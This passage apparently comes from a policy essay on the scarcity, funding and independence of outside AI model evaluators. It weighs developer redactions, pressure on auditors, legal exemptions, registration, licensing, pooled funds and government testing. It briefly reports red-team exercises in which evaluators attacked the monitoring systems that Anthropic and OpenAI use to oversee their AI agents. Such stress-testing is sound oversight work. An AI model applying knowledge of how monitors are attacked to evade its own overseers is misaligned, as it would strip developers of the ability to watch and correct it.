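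The right to publish varies even for the same evaluator and developer. METR stated that the companies in its Frontier Risk Report had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. In its later study of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure, and that METR conceded readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic may have had good reasons, because such evidence could help competitors. But readers who have to trust an evaluator's judgement need to know a good deal about its independence.

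Most evidence of pressure on evaluators comes from individual accounts, such as Rif Saurous's testimony in California and the remarks Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard. These accounts cannot show how common the problem is. A confidential survey of evaluators could show this with questions about how often they had softened a finding, lost access after a critical report or turned down work for lack of staff.

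### How a shortage changes the law

When legislators think there are too few evaluators, they tend to delay the requirement or allow exceptions to it. California's draft audit requirement was to start only in 2030, and a signatory of the EU Code can go ahead without an outside test if it searches for an evaluator and finds none. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but Khan notes that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore restrain developers less if CAISI lacked the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

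Such provisions are reasonable when the alternative is a duty nobody can meet, but they can also prolong the shortage. An evaluator is unlikely to hire a team of biologists for work that its clients can legally skip. If the AI Office published how many developers had searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one, and for which risks, evaluators and donors would know where more capacity is needed.

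A distant start date is less harmful if auditors train in the meantime. Four years would be enough to train many of them, but only if they had companies to practise on.

### Does early testing build the profession?

The argument for voluntary testing is that it gives evaluators this practice. In March 2026, for example, a METR staff member published the results of three weeks spent attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR could presumably reuse much of what it had learned, and at least one organisation would already know how to do such testing if a law later required it.

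Early demand from developers has done less to fund the profession. METR reported no income from services in 2024, and Apollo was still short of long-term funding after testing o1. The large sums came in 2026, when frontier models alarmed far more people, and METR's came from donors. Early testing may have helped by giving donors work to judge. Expected law could also have contributed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, told CNBC that he expected an influx of capital, though he is not a neutral forecaster because Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act.

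The objection is that developers choose who gains the experience needed to qualify. The Code requires outside evaluators to have experience testing models, and the best way to gain experience with unreleased models is to be invited by a developer. A critic who is never invited may never qualify, while a few familiar organisations become the default auditors. Those organisations would then depend on the companies they audit for their own standing.

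This seems a real danger, but that doesn't mean developers should have waited. Without early tests, the first auditors would have been just as dependent and less competent. The letter on evaluators' independence, which had more than 200 signatures by October according to Jefferson Public Radio, suggests giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff. OpenAI's choice of four assessors partly achieves this, but each covers a different subject, so none can easily check another's conclusions.

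### Registers, shared funds and public laboratories

Registration is the cheapest proposal. California's register will show buyers which auditors have met basic conditions, but it won't train anyone. If the state sets the conditions before good methods exist, it may register people for their skill at paperwork rather than their skill at evaluation. The cost would also burden small research groups more than large accounting firms.

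Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, goes further. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects it to create a market that attracts former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes. He argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for slowness, incompetence or high prices. He is probably right, but developers might also avoid strict verifiers. The threat of verifiers losing their licences is meant to prevent this, and how well it works would depend on whether the Commerce Department could recognise a bad assessment.

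Pooled funding deals with the client problem more directly. If someone other than the developer decided which evaluators a shared fund paid, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its fee. It could still lose access unless the developer also gave up the power to choose who gets it. Whoever ran the fund would also have considerable power over the profession. Shared money would help a small biology group more than it would help METR, which already has donors but can't find enough people.

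Khan raises the most ambitious possibility, that the government do the assessments itself. With roughly five laboratories to cover, she thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private profession from nothing. Government staff could use classified information and would not need to please clients. King wants private verifiers to do the assessments but also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. At $500,000 per evaluator, that would pay for 200 people, almost three times the larger estimate of how many the laws would require.

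However, the government would have to recruit from the same small pool, and civil service pay rarely comes near $503,000. Khan notes that the government also lacks the developers' methods and secure access to their models, although it could acquire both. A government can also silence its evaluators, as the Trump administration did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.
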